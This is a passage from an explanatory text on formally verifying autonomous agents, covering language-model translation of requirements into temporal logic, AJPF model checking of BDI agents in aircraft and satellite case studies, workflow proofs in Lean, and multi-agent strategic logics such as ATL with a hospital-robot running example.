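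Ranking the requirements resolves only some conflicts. Abeywickrama and colleagues imagine a self-driving car in a market square where people keep wandering across the road. If safety always comes first, the car waits until the way is completely clear, which may take all day. A human driver would creep forward. To let the car do the same, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable for how much progress, a trade-off that no traffic law quantifies.

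### How accurately language models translate requirements

Few engineers can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate English requirements into it. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe language-model agents and report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one benchmark had the right meaning.

Both figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well models translate English descriptions of a starting position and a goal into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a language for describing planning tasks to a computer. The tasks included stacking blocks and carrying balls between rooms. The lower figure is for GPT-4o without any examples, and the higher one is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model that Zuo and colleagues had trained on the task. Both models date from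 2024, so we can infer little about current ones from this range.

Zuo and colleagues found that 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a task that a planning program could solve, but most described the wrong task. To detect this, they converted each translation and the correct answer into graphs, added any facts that the goal implied and checked whether the graphs matched. The test was strict about object types. Many errors arose because the models added types that the task's definition did not use, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored that mistake. The study also covered only descriptions of tasks, not safety rules.

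More recent results for temporal logic are better. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 1,475 formulas at random, converted them into English with fixed rules and had language models paraphrase the results. Five models then translated the paraphrases back into formulas. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a formula with the same meaning as the original 67.7% of the time without examples and 69.0% with a few. GPT-5.5 scored 62.8% and 66.8%, and the weakest model scored 44.5% and 46.7%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became longer and had more nested time operators.

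Some of the random formulas in this test were far more complicated than anything a hospital would write. But the sentences used placeholders such as "prop1", so the models never had to work out what "in the way" means. The English paraphrases also caused some of the errors. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that every model had got wrong and rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about 10 percentage points.

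Scores for translating requirements into temporal logic vary widely from test to test. The specialised system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced formulas with the right meaning only 27.8% of the time, although older general-purpose models such as GPT-4o scored between 7.1% and 15.4% on the same test. In *LTLGuard* (2026), the small model Mistral-Nemo-12B improved from 31.4% to 67.1% when the software forced it to follow the grammar of temporal logic and supplied relevant examples. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) judged by hand 450 translations of 15 real requirements from seven software projects. They conclude that current models are becoming useful assistants for this work, but their sample of requirements is small.

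If about 30% of translations are wrong, a hospital with 50 requirements would get about 15 wrong formulas. That is acceptable for a first draft that somebody will check, but not for formulas that go straight to a proof tool.

### Catching a mistranslation

Suppose the hospital requires that a robot's medicine drawer be unlocked only while a nurse's badge is on the reader. The correct formula is G (unlocked → badge). A model that reverses the implication writes G (badge → unlocked), which a permanently unlocked drawer satisfies. A proof tool would correctly report that this drawer meets the formula, but the hospital would have proof of the wrong requirement. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance. It is worse than no proof, because people may stop looking for the fault.

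Automatic checks of the formula alone catch few of these errors. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, 86.2% of the formulas were grammatical, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, and at most about a third of those had the right meaning. The backwards drawer formula would also pass these checks.

Somebody who knows what the hospital wants therefore has to be involved. Bayat and colleagues use fixed rules to convert each formula back into English, so that the English reflects the formula as written, and ask the user to confirm it. A language model also provides an explanation, but the user's approval applies only to the rule-based version. Newcomb and Ochoa ask a language model to match each phrase of the requirement to a part of the formula, and they discuss software that draws a formula as a timeline.

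Reading the formula may not be enough for the drawer rule, since people easily confuse "if" with "only if". It is more reliable to write a few short runs before the translation and label each one acceptable or unacceptable. One run would have an unlocked drawer and no badge, which the backwards formula would wrongly accept. The certifier can also give the proof tool a deliberately faulty robot, such as one whose drawer is always unlocked. If that robot passes, the formula is wrong. The same test exposes the weakness of the patient rule, which a robot without a camera passes.

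Repeating the translation can reveal ambiguity. Newcomb and Ochoa had each model translate each requirement five times and calculated the proportion of the ten pairs of translations that matched. If four of the five translations agree, six pairs match, which gives a score of 0.6. A low score suggests that the English needs rewriting, but a high score may only mean that the model makes the same mistake every time.

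Other systems ask the user clarifying questions or break a long requirement into simpler parts. Dantas and colleagues found that both methods reduce errors but do not eliminate them, and that no study had reported an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks.

### What nobody can yet specify

Abeywickrama and colleagues list requirements that researchers do not know how to write precisely enough to check. Some are rules that people use judgement to interpret. Under the UK Highway Code, drivers who have overtaken should move back to the left as soon as they can but not "cut in", and the Code does not specify a distance. They should also not pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down, which depends on what the other driver does.

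In other cases the knowledge exists only in experts' heads. Radiologists have never fully written down what they look for in a scan, so the requirement for an automated reader may just be that it agrees with them. A system can meet that requirement by relying on irrelevant features of the images.

Some requirements also change after certification. A powered mobility device for a disabled child should give less or different help as the child's skills develop, but most methods assume that the developer can settle the requirements before the system goes into use. Learning systems need requirements for conditions outside their training, such as wind unlike any a drone was trained in. Engineers can specify each robot in a swarm in the usual way, but they lack good methods for specifying the behaviour that emerges from the whole group.

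People have not agreed on some requirements, and better translation would not help with those. Fairness has several definitions, and a system often cannot satisfy all of them at once. The social norms that pedestrians and drivers follow have no written standard. Guidelines call for systems to explain their decisions without defining what counts as an explanation. Fisher and colleagues add that regulators, manufacturers and the public would have to agree on what ethical behaviour is before anyone could verify it.

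Abeywickrama and colleagues published their list in 2022 as a set of research problems and did not claim that any was impossible to solve. In the meantime, a developer can sometimes narrow the operating conditions so that the machine never has to make the difficult judgement. The hospital robot could stop and call a porter whenever it detects more than two people in the corridor, a rule that anyone can check. This solution would not work for the car in the market square, which has no one to call.

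## Proving what a single agent will choose

Model checking can cover an agent with too many paths to test, because it explores states rather than paths. If two paths lead to the same beliefs, goals and half-finished plans, the same things can happen next, so the checker explores them only once.

Most model checkers work on a simplified description of the program, which an engineer writes separately and may get wrong. Program model checking runs the program itself. Java PathFinder, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, does this for Java programs. Wherever more than one thing could happen next, it saves the state, follows one branch, then goes back and follows the others.

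Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends this tool to BDI agents. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes its library of Java components for beliefs, goals, plans and intentions, from which a developer can build an interpreter for an agent language. The interpreter notifies the checker whenever the agent reaches a state that matters to the proof. Most of the case studies below use Gwendolen, a language with such an interpreter. Gwendolen plans have the three parts described earlier.

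AJPF is still in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it because it checks the code the robot will run and does so in advance, without slowing the robot down. *Safe-ROS* (2025) uses it to check a BDI agent that serves as a robot's safety function.

AJPF's requirements combine temporal logic with statements about the agent. For Robot A, the main ones are:

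- believesA(p): p is in Robot A's belief store, or the interpreter can deduce it from what is there.
- goalA(p): p is one of Robot A's current goals.
- intendsA(p): p is a current goal and Robot A has selected a plan for it.
- doesA(a): the last action that changed the environment was a, and Robot A took it.

### One requirement, step by step

Suppose the hospital requires Robot A to enter the corridor only when it believes the corridor is clear:

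G (doesA(enter) → believesA(clear))

The Corridor plan seems to guarantee this, because its context condition is that the robot believes the corridor is clear. The plan's body is to drive to the corridor entrance, enter, cross, and hand over the load. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) sets out a method that a certifier could apply to this robot as follows.

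1. Isolate the agent. Keep its beliefs, goals and plans, and remove the motors, sensors and map.
2. List every belief that could arrive from outside. Other software turns the sensor readings into these beliefs, so the list can come from that software's code. Suppose there are only two, "the corridor is clear" and "both lifts are working".
3. Replace the outside world with a small program that supplies a random combination of these beliefs each time the robot acts. With two beliefs, there are four combinations.
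4. Run the agent in AJPF. The checker treats each random choice as a branching point and follows all the branches, testing the formula at every state.
5. If the formula fails, read the counterexample, which is the sequence of states that led to the failure. Then correct the plans and run the check again.

If Robot A uses the Corridor plan whenever it applies, it selects that plan for two of the four combinations at the pharmacy. In both cases it drives to the entrance, where the program again supplies any of the four combinations, making eight branches. In four of them, the robot no longer believes the corridor is clear but enters anyway, because the interpreter tests the context condition only when it selects a plan. AJPF would stop at the first of these four branches and print the sequence: the robot believes the corridor is clear, selects the Corridor plan, drives to the entrance, learns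 that the corridor is not clear, and enters.

The developer can fix this by making "cross the corridor" a separate goal with its own plan and context condition, so the interpreter checks the belief again at the entrance. The formula then holds on every branch.

The proof still depends on when beliefs can change. Dennis and colleagues assumed in their satellite study that reasoning takes no time and that new information arrives only when the agent acts, which limits the number of branches to check. Under these assumptions, no patient can step into the corridor between the robot's check and its first movement. This could happen in a real hospital, so the certifier should ask how long that interval is.

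Supplying every combination also produces some that make no physical sense. In a study of cruise control, Dennis and colleagues had to consider a driver who was braking and accelerating at once. Such cases lengthen the search and can cause false alarms, but a proof that covers them also covers all the realistic ones. They may also occur in practice, since a faulty sensor can send contradictory data.

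### An aircraft with two fuel levels

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014) applied AJPF to a simulated unmanned aircraft. Its Gwendolen agent, called the Executive, decides when to taxi, take off, avoid other aircraft and land, and leaves the details to a route planner and a flight control system. The team wrote 23 properties based on the rules of the air and on interviews with experts about airmanship.

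Three of the rules became the same formula. One requires aircraft that approach head-on to turn right, another makes the commander responsible for avoiding collisions, and the third forbids flying dangerously close to other aircraft. The formula requires that whenever the Executive believes there is an intruder aircraft, it eventually believes that it has switched to its "emergency avoid" phase. The Executive can only switch phases, because the planner calculates the turn. The proof therefore doesn't show that the aircraft turns right, or that the Executive switches soon enough.

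Most of the properties held the first time. One that failed required the Executive to eventually delete each belief about its fuel level. If it kept an old belief, the Executive could hold two different fuel levels at once, use the wrong one and approve a route for which it had too little fuel. AJPF found a violation after 5 minutes 41 seconds and 28 states. The counterexample ended with the aircraft parked at its destination and an old fuel belief still stored.

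Webster and colleagues found that the Executive received its fuel level at three points in the flight, but its plans deleted the fuel-level belief at only two. They added the missing deletion to one plan and ran the check again. AJPF searched 365 states in 1 hour 58 minutes 46 seconds and found no error. The second run took about 20 times as long as the first because the checker can stop at the first error, but must finish the search to prove that there is none.

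The simulated flights had missed this error because the aircraft always had enough fuel. To expose it, a tester might have had to bring the aircraft close to its destination without enough fuel to land. AJPF didn't need that scenario because the property it was checking was about the contents of the belief store.

Some rules involve distances, which a list of yes/no beliefs leaves out. To check that the aircraft stays at least 500 feet from others, Webster and colleagues built a model with positions, speeds and headings. They varied the range of the aircraft's sensor from 5,096 to 6,096 metres in one-metre steps, and the aircraft kept the required distance every time. But this model was less general, because it contained only one intruder, approaching head-on at the same altitude.

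The model was also too optimistic. At the longest sensor range, the two aircraft came within 1,129 feet of each other in the model, but within 820 feet in a more detailed flight simulator. Webster and colleagues noticed that the aircraft in their model turned instantly. When they added a realistic turning rate, the closest distance fell to 929 feet, still 109 feet more than in the simulator. Both distances are well above the limit, but if the model had given 550 feet, an error of this size would have hidden a violation.

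### Satellites and vehicle convoys

The satellite study tested the method on code that its developers had not written with verification in mind. They had already tested it in simulation and on physical satellites in a laboratory. Each satellite has to reach its place in a formation, and if a fuel line to a thruster breaks, it should switch to the spare line. Dennis and colleagues ran these checks on a laptop:

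| What AJPF proved about one satellite | Faults the environment could report | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the agent always receives a route when it asks, and following the route always works, it eventually believes it is holding its position | None | 33 | 10 seconds |
| If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | Any of three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |
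| If planning and routes succeed, switching fuel lines works and no fault is beyond repair, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | One thruster | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |

The third result does not cover faults in the other two thrusters, because including them would have made the search too large to finish in a reasonable time. This problem is general, because each additional yes/no belief doubles the number of combinations. Ten beliefs give 1,024 combinations each time the agent acts, and 20 give more than a million. A certifier should therefore ask for a list of the inputs the proof covered.

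The model checking also exposed gaps in the plans that testing had missed. For example, the agent might learn that another thruster had broken after it had already abandoned a manoeuvre, or receive a report that a thruster it had just repaired was broken again. Dennis and colleagues added plans for these cases.

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) reports that AJPF took 12 hours to check some properties of a vehicle's agent, and concludes that it can't practically verify a whole platoon, or convoy. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) points out that AJPF also can't check timing. The 2016 study therefore used AJPF for the agent's decisions and another model checker, Uppaal, for timing. Uppaal can't run Gwendolen code, so the researchers gave it a simplified model of the agent. The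 timing results hold for the real agent only if that model is accurate.

### From beliefs to the world

For Robot A, AJPF proves that in every run of this program, with every sequence of the listed inputs, the robot enters the corridor only when it believes the corridor is clear. *Verifying autonomous systems* distinguishes an agent that knowingly chooses a dangerous action from one that chooses one because its information is wrong. It argues that ruling out the first kind matters most, and that we similarly judge people by whether they made a competent decision with the information they had. This is reasonable for deciding who or what was at fault, but a robot that wrongly believes the corridor is clear may still hurt a patient.

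Suppose a patient has fallen and is lying below the beam of Robot A's laser scanner. The robot believes the corridor is clear, enters and hits the patient, yet the formula that AJPF proved still holds. As with the earlier patient rule, the certifier needs a connecting requirement, here G (believesA(clear) → clear), to derive the rule about the world, G (doesA(enter) → clear).

Dennis and colleagues worked through an example of this kind with a rescue robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a trapped person. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. They then added three assumptions:

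- The robot believes it sees the person if, and only if, both are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a square if, and only if, it really is there.
- The person stays still.

From these, a separate logic program proved that the robot finds the person. Without the third assumption the proof fails, because the person could keep moving and never be in the same square as the robot.

Each assumption needs its own evidence. For Robot A, the hospital could test the scanner in the real corridor, with people standing, sitting and lying down. These tests would produce an error rate rather than a proof. If the robot wrongly believes the corridor is clear on one entry in 1,000, and makes 40 deliveries a day with one entry each, it will enter an occupied corridor about once every 25 days. Further work on the plans would not make this less frequent. The hospital would need a better scanner,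 or a bumper that stops the motors on contact.

Sometimes the additional evidence is also a proof. Before the cruise control study, other researchers had proved that cars never collide if they follow certain rules. One rule lets a car accelerate only if the gap ahead is large enough for it to accelerate throughout its reaction time and then brake gently without hitting the car in front, even if that car brakes as hard as it can. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent with additional goals, such as driving at the speed limit and returning to the left-hand lane after overtaking. AJPF proved that the agent still accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe. Together, the two proofs rule out collisions caused by accelerating too close to the car in front, as long as the software calculates the gap correctly and the cars brake as well as the rules assume.

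### Is formal verification too narrow?

Winikoff argues that formal verification alone is too narrow to assure us that an agent system will behave properly. The case studies support this view. The proofs about the aircraft assume accurate sensors, a planner that chooses safe routes and a control system that follows them. A proof also cannot detect a wrong requirement, such as the Warsaw Airbus's definition of being on the ground.

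The Liverpool researchers reply that engineers should verify each part of the system with a different method and combine the results. They can prove what the agent will choose, analyse the control system mathematically and test the sensors. Dennis and colleagues argue that this also makes the assumptions easier to see. In a single model of the robot and its surroundings, the assumptions are hidden in the code, where even the model's builders may overlook them. If the hospital later replaces Robot A's scanner, it can measure the new one's error rate and keep the proof about the plans, provided the new scanner supplies the same beliefs.

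This reply works best when the parts rely on the same precise statement. In the cruise control study, both proofs used the same formula for a safe gap. "The corridor is clear" is much vaguer. The person who tests the scanner may count a corridor as clear when a drip stand is against the wall, while the person who wrote the plans took "clear" to mean empty. The robot could then hit the drip stand even though both people did their jobs correctly.

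The modular approach also can't guarantee that somebody has thought of every assumption, although a formal derivation helps. Dennis and colleagues could not complete the rescue robot's proof until they wrote down that the person stays still, an assumption that an informal argument might have left out.

Winikoff's objection is a good reason not to certify an agent on a proof alone, which the modular approach doesn't propose. Proof is still worth including, because AJPF found errors in both the aircraft and the satellites that simulation had missed.

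### Proving a workflow

AJPF needs a plan library, which a language-model agent doesn't have. But many developers give such an agent a workflow, which is a fixed set of steps with an instruction to the model at each one. A computer can check how these steps fit together. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) translates workflows into Lean 4, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

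Their system first checks the workflow's structure, for example that the agent can reach every step and that no step uses an unset variable. It then gives each step preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and postconditions, which should be true when it ends. Lean checks that the inputs and earlier steps supply everything each step requires. Suppose Robot A's workflow is to read the delivery order, choose a route and issue driving commands. If choosing a route requires the name of the ward, but reading the order doesn't record it, the check fails before the robot moves.

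In one of the workflows that Wang and colleagues tested, the agent had to fix a software bug and then verify the fix. The verification step needed details from the previous step, but they were unavailable because the workflow ran every step without the conversation history. Lean detected this without running the agent.

The proof assumes that if a step's preconditions are true when it starts, the model can produce a result that makes its postconditions true. Wang and colleagues call this assumption LLMExec. They make it because language models usually do short tasks well, but they don't prove it. The assumption is also weak, because it covers only what the model can do. Even if it holds at every step, the workflow can succeed but won't necessarily do so every time. By contrast, AJPF's result for Robot A covers every branch.

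Another part of the system checks whether the assumption held in a particular run by searching the run's record for the step that went wrong. It uses Lean and ordinary programs where it can, and a language model for conditions stated only in English.

For each of two kinds of task, Wang and colleagues compared three workflows that passed the check with three that failed, using five language models. On 50 hard software problems, the agents solved an average of 58.3% with the workflows that passed and 43.5% with those that failed. On 100 questions about AI research papers, the averages were 36.6% and 27.5%. With so few workflows, it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the faults that Lean detected. Even with the workflows that passed, the agents failed on about 42% of the software problems and 63% of the questions.

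Small error rates at each step may partly explain this, as in the 79-step chain discussed earlier. The 12 workflows averaged about 14 steps. If a model had an independent 5% chance of error at each step and could not recover from errors, it would complete all 14 steps only 49% of the time.

A language model also wrote the preconditions and postconditions. Wang and colleagues checked all 1,460 by hand and found 36 errors, or about 2.5%. Correcting them did not change whether any workflow passed. But all 36 conditions were too weak, which can let a faulty workflow pass.

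### Proving a single plan

A workflow leaves open how the model carries out each step, so the certifier may also want to check the plan the model writes. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues tested whether a model checker could identify plans that reach their goals. They used a set of planning problems in English, each with a starting situation, a list of possible actions, a goal and a proposed plan that might or might not reach it.

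A language model translated each problem and plan into a Kripke structure: a set of states, the possible starting states, the transitions between states, and what is true in each state. Each action in the plan became a transition that had its effect only if the action's preconditions held. The goal became the formula F goal. NuSMV, a standard model checker, then determined whether the plan reached the goal. For comparison, Ramani and colleagues asked the same language models to judge the plans directly.

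| Language model | Method | Plans with no verdict | Correct verdicts, among plans that received one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Translation and NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgement | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | Translation and NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 | Direct judgement | 0% | 99.6% |

Both models did better without the model checker. If plans with no verdict count as failures, GPT-5 with NuSMV judged about 89% of all plans correctly and took about three times as long as GPT-5 alone. Newer models may translate more accurately, but they would have to close the accuracy gap before translation improved the verdicts.

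Ramani and colleagues still favour the formal method because a direct judgement comes with no guarantee. However, the guarantee covers only the translated plan. They found that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. Mistranslated requirements can create the same false assurance. A certifier could rely more on this method if the model had to write its plan in a formal language from the start, as in Soteria, rather than have it translated from English.

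### The model that writes the plans

A proof about one plan doesn't apply to the next one. For a robot that plans with a language model, the equivalent of AJPF's result would be a proof that the model never writes a plan that breaks the rule, whatever its prompt and history. Neither study attempts this. Wang and colleagues assume the model can do each step, and Ramani and colleagues check one finished plan at a time.

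Such a proof would be much harder than the one for Robot A's BDI agent, which receives one of four combinations of beliefs each time it acts. Wang and colleagues allowed their language models inputs of up to 163,840 tokens (words or parts of words). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs of that length has more than 800,000 digits. No checker could try them all, so a proof would have to cover huge sets of inputs at once.

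It is also hard to prove that a language model will never choose a bad plan, because the model usually selects each token at random, and even unlikely tokens have a nonzero probability. Unless the software excludes those tokens, the model has some chance, however tiny, of writing any plan. A proof would have to show that the probability of a bad plan is low enough, or apply to the software that carries out the plan instead.

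Some rules can be proved without any assumption about the language model. Suppose the model can only send a request for Robot A to enter the corridor, and a small BDI agent decides whether to pass the request to the wheels. The certifier can treat the request as one more yes/no input, which raises the number of combinations from four to eight. AJPF could prove that the robot enters only when the BDI agent believes the corridor is clear. The proof would not show that the model ever sends the request.

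## Proving what a fixed group of agents can and will do

Two robots can each follow their rules correctly and still fail as a pair. In the hospital example, when a robot outside the corridor detects the other one entering, it uses its Wait plan and stops at the entrance until the other has left. Suppose Robot A reaches the pharmacy end just as Robot B reaches the ward end. Each detects the other entering, so each stops and waits for the other to leave. Because neither is in the corridor, they both wait until somebody intervenes.

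This is a deadlock, a state in which each part of a system waits for another and none can continue. A proof about Robot A alone would not reveal it, because Robot A is right to wait for a robot that is entering. The certifier has to model both robots together, which is possible for a fixed group because the certifier knows how many agents there are and what program each one runs.

### Finding the deadlock

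In a minimal model, each robot is either away, waiting at its entrance, or crossing. A robot that is away can arrive at its entrance at any time. A waiting robot starts to cross only if the other robot is away, and a crossing robot can leave, which returns it to the away state. For simplicity, one robot moves at a time. Each robot has three local states, so the pair has nine joint states. A model checker starts with both robots away, follows every possible move, and reaches eight of the nine.

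| Robot A | Robot B | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Away | Away | Either robot arrives |
| At entrance | Away | A starts to cross, or B arrives |
| Away | At entrance | B starts to cross, or A arrives |
| Crossing | Away | A leaves, or B arrives |
| Away | Crossing | B leaves, or A arrives |
| Crossing | At entrance | A leaves |
| At entrance | Crossing | B leaves |
| At entrance | At entrance | Nothing |

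The checker never reaches the state in which both robots are crossing, which proves the rule G ¬(inA ∧ inB) for this model. It also finds the deadlock in the last row, with a two-step counterexample in which A arrives and then B arrives.

If the developer fixed this by letting Robot A go first whenever both are waiting, the checker would report a loop in which Robot B never crosses, because Robot A might cross, come back and claim priority again before Robot B has moved off. A better rule is that the robot that crossed last gives way. The model must then record which robot crossed last, and this raises the number of reachable joint states from 8 to 12. None of the 12 is a deadlock. Each robot waits for at most one crossing by the other, provided that a robot always goes on its turn. If Robot A's wheels jam at the entrance on its turn, Robot B waits forever.

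### What an agent knows

The corridor rules describe what always or eventually happens, and temporal logic expresses them for two robots just as it does for one. A certifier may also need to check what one agent knows about the others. *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard definition, under which an agent knows a statement if it is true in every joint state that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one.

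Suppose each robot's scanner covers only its own half of the corridor. Robot A sees nobody in the half near the pharmacy, but its scanner would give the same reading if a patient were standing in the half near the ward. Robot A therefore doesn't know that the corridor is clear, even if it is. If Robot B sees nobody in its half either, the robots have distributed knowledge that the corridor is clear, meaning that they would know it if they combined what they see. Common knowledge is stronger, and requires that both robots know the corridor is clear, that both know that both know it, and so on.

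The rule G (doesA(enter) → knowsA(clear)) would fail in this model, and the counterexample would show the developer that the robots need to exchange scanner readings. Knowledge, unlike belief, is true by definition, so a robot that satisfies this rule enters the corridor only when it is clear. But this is guaranteed only in the model, because a real robot with an imperfect scanner may "know" something false.

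### What a group can bring about

Other properties concern what an agent can guarantee when it does not control the others. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, introduced a logic for such properties, usually shortened to ATL. Its formulas follow three rules:

- A basic statement, such as inA, is a formula.
- If p and q are formulas, so are ¬p and p ∨ q. The symbols ∧ and → are abbreviations built from these.
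- If C is a set of agents, then ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X p, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G p and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(p U q) are formulas. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F p is short for ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(true U p).

A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's next action for every history it might have seen. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G p is true in a state if the agents in C, called the coalition, have strategies that keep p true forever, whatever the other agents do. The other operators work the same way. If C is empty, no agent is bound to a strategy, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G p means that p is always true on every possible run.

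For Robot B, a hospital might require:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (loadedB → ⟨⟨B⟩⟩F deliveredB)

This means that whenever Robot B has a load, it can guarantee that it will eventually deliver the load, whatever Robot A does. If the corridor is the only route, the formula is false even with the improved give-way rule, because Robot A could stop in the corridor and stay there. Replacing ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ with ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ makes the formula true, because the two robots can deliver the load if they cooperate. The original formula is also true if Robot B can use the basement, the lifts work, and Robot A cannot block them.

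Alur and colleagues illustrate the same difference with computer processors that share a memory. An earlier requirement, meant to rule out deadlocks, was that a processor could always eventually read and write if all the processors cooperated. Their ATL version requires that the processor can do this no matter what the others do. A certifier should ask for this stronger version when different companies supply the agents, since nobody can assume that one company's agent will help another's.

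ATL describes what agents can do, which may differ from what they will do. Robot B may be able to guarantee delivery through the basement but have a plan library that always selects the corridor. If B's program leaves only one possible action in each state, there is no difference between what it can do and what it will do. Otherwise the certifier also needs evidence about which action B will choose. Akintunde and colleagues therefore say that one agent should trust another with a task only if it can verify that the other has the ability, knowledge and intention to do it. They give the example of a delivery vehicle that has always succeeded before but now lacks the ability because its battery is low.

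### Having a winning strategy without knowing which it is

Suppose Robot B has an urgent load and time to try only one of two routes, the corridor or the basement. It learns from a message that a patient has collapsed on one of them, but not which one. Taking the clear route is a winning strategy, so one exists wherever the patient is, but Robot B cannot tell which route is clear.

Whether ⟨⟨B⟩⟩F deliveredB is true here depends on which version of the logic is used. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two. Under objective semantics, the strategy has to succeed only from the actual state, so the formula is true. Under subjective semantics, the same strategy has to succeed from every state the coalition's members consider possible, so the formula is false. A hospital needs the subjective version, because the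 robot has to choose a route without seeing the actual state.

A tool's settings can cause a similar error. MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015), can check strategies with or without requiring them to be uniform, which means that an agent takes the same action in all states that look the same to it. Without this requirement, the tool may let Robot B take the basement when the patient is in the corridor and the corridor when the patient is in the basement, although the robot cannot tell these cases apart. Lomuscio and colleagues call this "guessing". MCMAS would then report that Robot B can always deliver the load, whereas with the uniform option on, it would report that Robot B can't. A certifier given a proof about strategies should therefore ask which setting produced it.

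### Why groups are expensive to check

A robot with ten positions and five battery levels has 50 local states. Two such robots have up to 50² = 2,500 joint states, and ten have up to 50¹⁰, or about 9.8 × 10¹⁶. A checker examining a billion states per second would need about three years to cover all the joint states of ten robots. Many of these states may be unreachable, as one of the nine in the corridor model was, but a checker has to compute which ones.

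The main difficulty in determining what the agents will do is the number of joint states. Determining what they can do may be much harder, depending on what the agents see and remember. The table gives published results for ATL.

| What the agents see and remember | Cost if the model lists every state | Cost if the model is a compact program |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | Proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula | EXP-complete |
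| Part of the state, with no memory of earlier states | Δ₂ᴾ | Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete |
| Part of the state, with a perfect memory | EXPTIME-complete if each coalition is a single agent; undecidable if agents cooperate | Undecidable if agents cooperate |

Alur and colleagues published the linear-time result in the first row and the results for perfect memory. The other results come from He and colleagues, who proved the Pᴺᴱˣᴾ result and collected the rest from earlier work. EXP and EXPTIME both name the problems a computer can solve in exponential time, and "complete" means a problem is among the hardest in its class. Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems a computer could solve quickly if it got instant answers to certain hard questions, such as whether any combination of values makes a logical formula true. Pᴺᴱˣᴾ is similar, but the questions are exponentially harder.

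The linear complexity is less helpful than it looks, because the list of states for ten robots would have up to 9.8 × 10¹⁶ entries. Engineers instead write a compact program from which the checker generates the states, so the last column is closer to the complexity they face. He and colleagues also found that requiring the agents to know which strategy wins can make checking harder. For compact models and questions about a single step, the objective version needs only polynomial memory (it is in PSPACE), but the subjective version is already Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete.

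"Undecidable" means that no program can give the right answer for every model, however long it runs. Alur and colleagues based this result on an unpublished one by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea gave the first published proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). They showed how to turn any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, into a game for three agents. Agents 1 and 2 try to avoid an error state forever, while agent 3 chooses between branches that represent the cells of the machine's memory tape and the boundaries between them.

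Agent 1 cannot tell the branches in certain neighbouring pairs apart, so it must act the same way in both, and agent 2 is constrained in the same way for other pairs. This forces the agents to pass information from cell to cell exactly as the machine would, and they can avoid the error forever only if the machine never halts. No program can decide for every Turing machine whether it halts, so no model checker can decide for every game whether agents 1 and 2 have a winning strategy.

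A particular hospital may still be possible to check. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, proved that the problem is decidable for some classes of system, including those with hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything the agents below it see. For example, a system has this hierarchy if a supervisor receives all of Robot A's readings and Robot A receives all of Robot B's, but not if two robots each see only their own half of the corridor.

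Another solution is to consider only strategies without memory, as MCMAS does. If Robot B can guarantee delivery without memory, it can also do so with a memory that it ignores, so a positive answer still holds when memory is allowed. A negative answer may only mean that the robot needs to remember something, such as which route it has already tried. The developer can add a limited memory to the local state, but this greatly increases the number of states. If a robot has ten possible observations and remembers the last three, its 50 local states become 50,000, and two robots have up to 2.5 billion joint states.

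### Checking many states at once

MCMAS uses symbolic model checking, which processes sets of joint states together instead of listing the states one by one. It stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes/no questions with the duplicate parts merged. The single condition "Robot A is not crossing" can stand for billions of joint states, and MCMAS can compute all their possible next states at once. This works well when the system is regular enough for the diagrams to stay small.

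Lomuscio and colleagues tested MCMAS on the dining cryptographers, a standard puzzle about privacy. Either one of a group of cryptographers or their employer has paid for the group's dinner. The cryptographers want to find out whether one of them paid without revealing who. Each tosses a coin and shows it to the neighbour on the right. Each then announces whether the two coins they can see are the same or different, except that a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that one of them paid.

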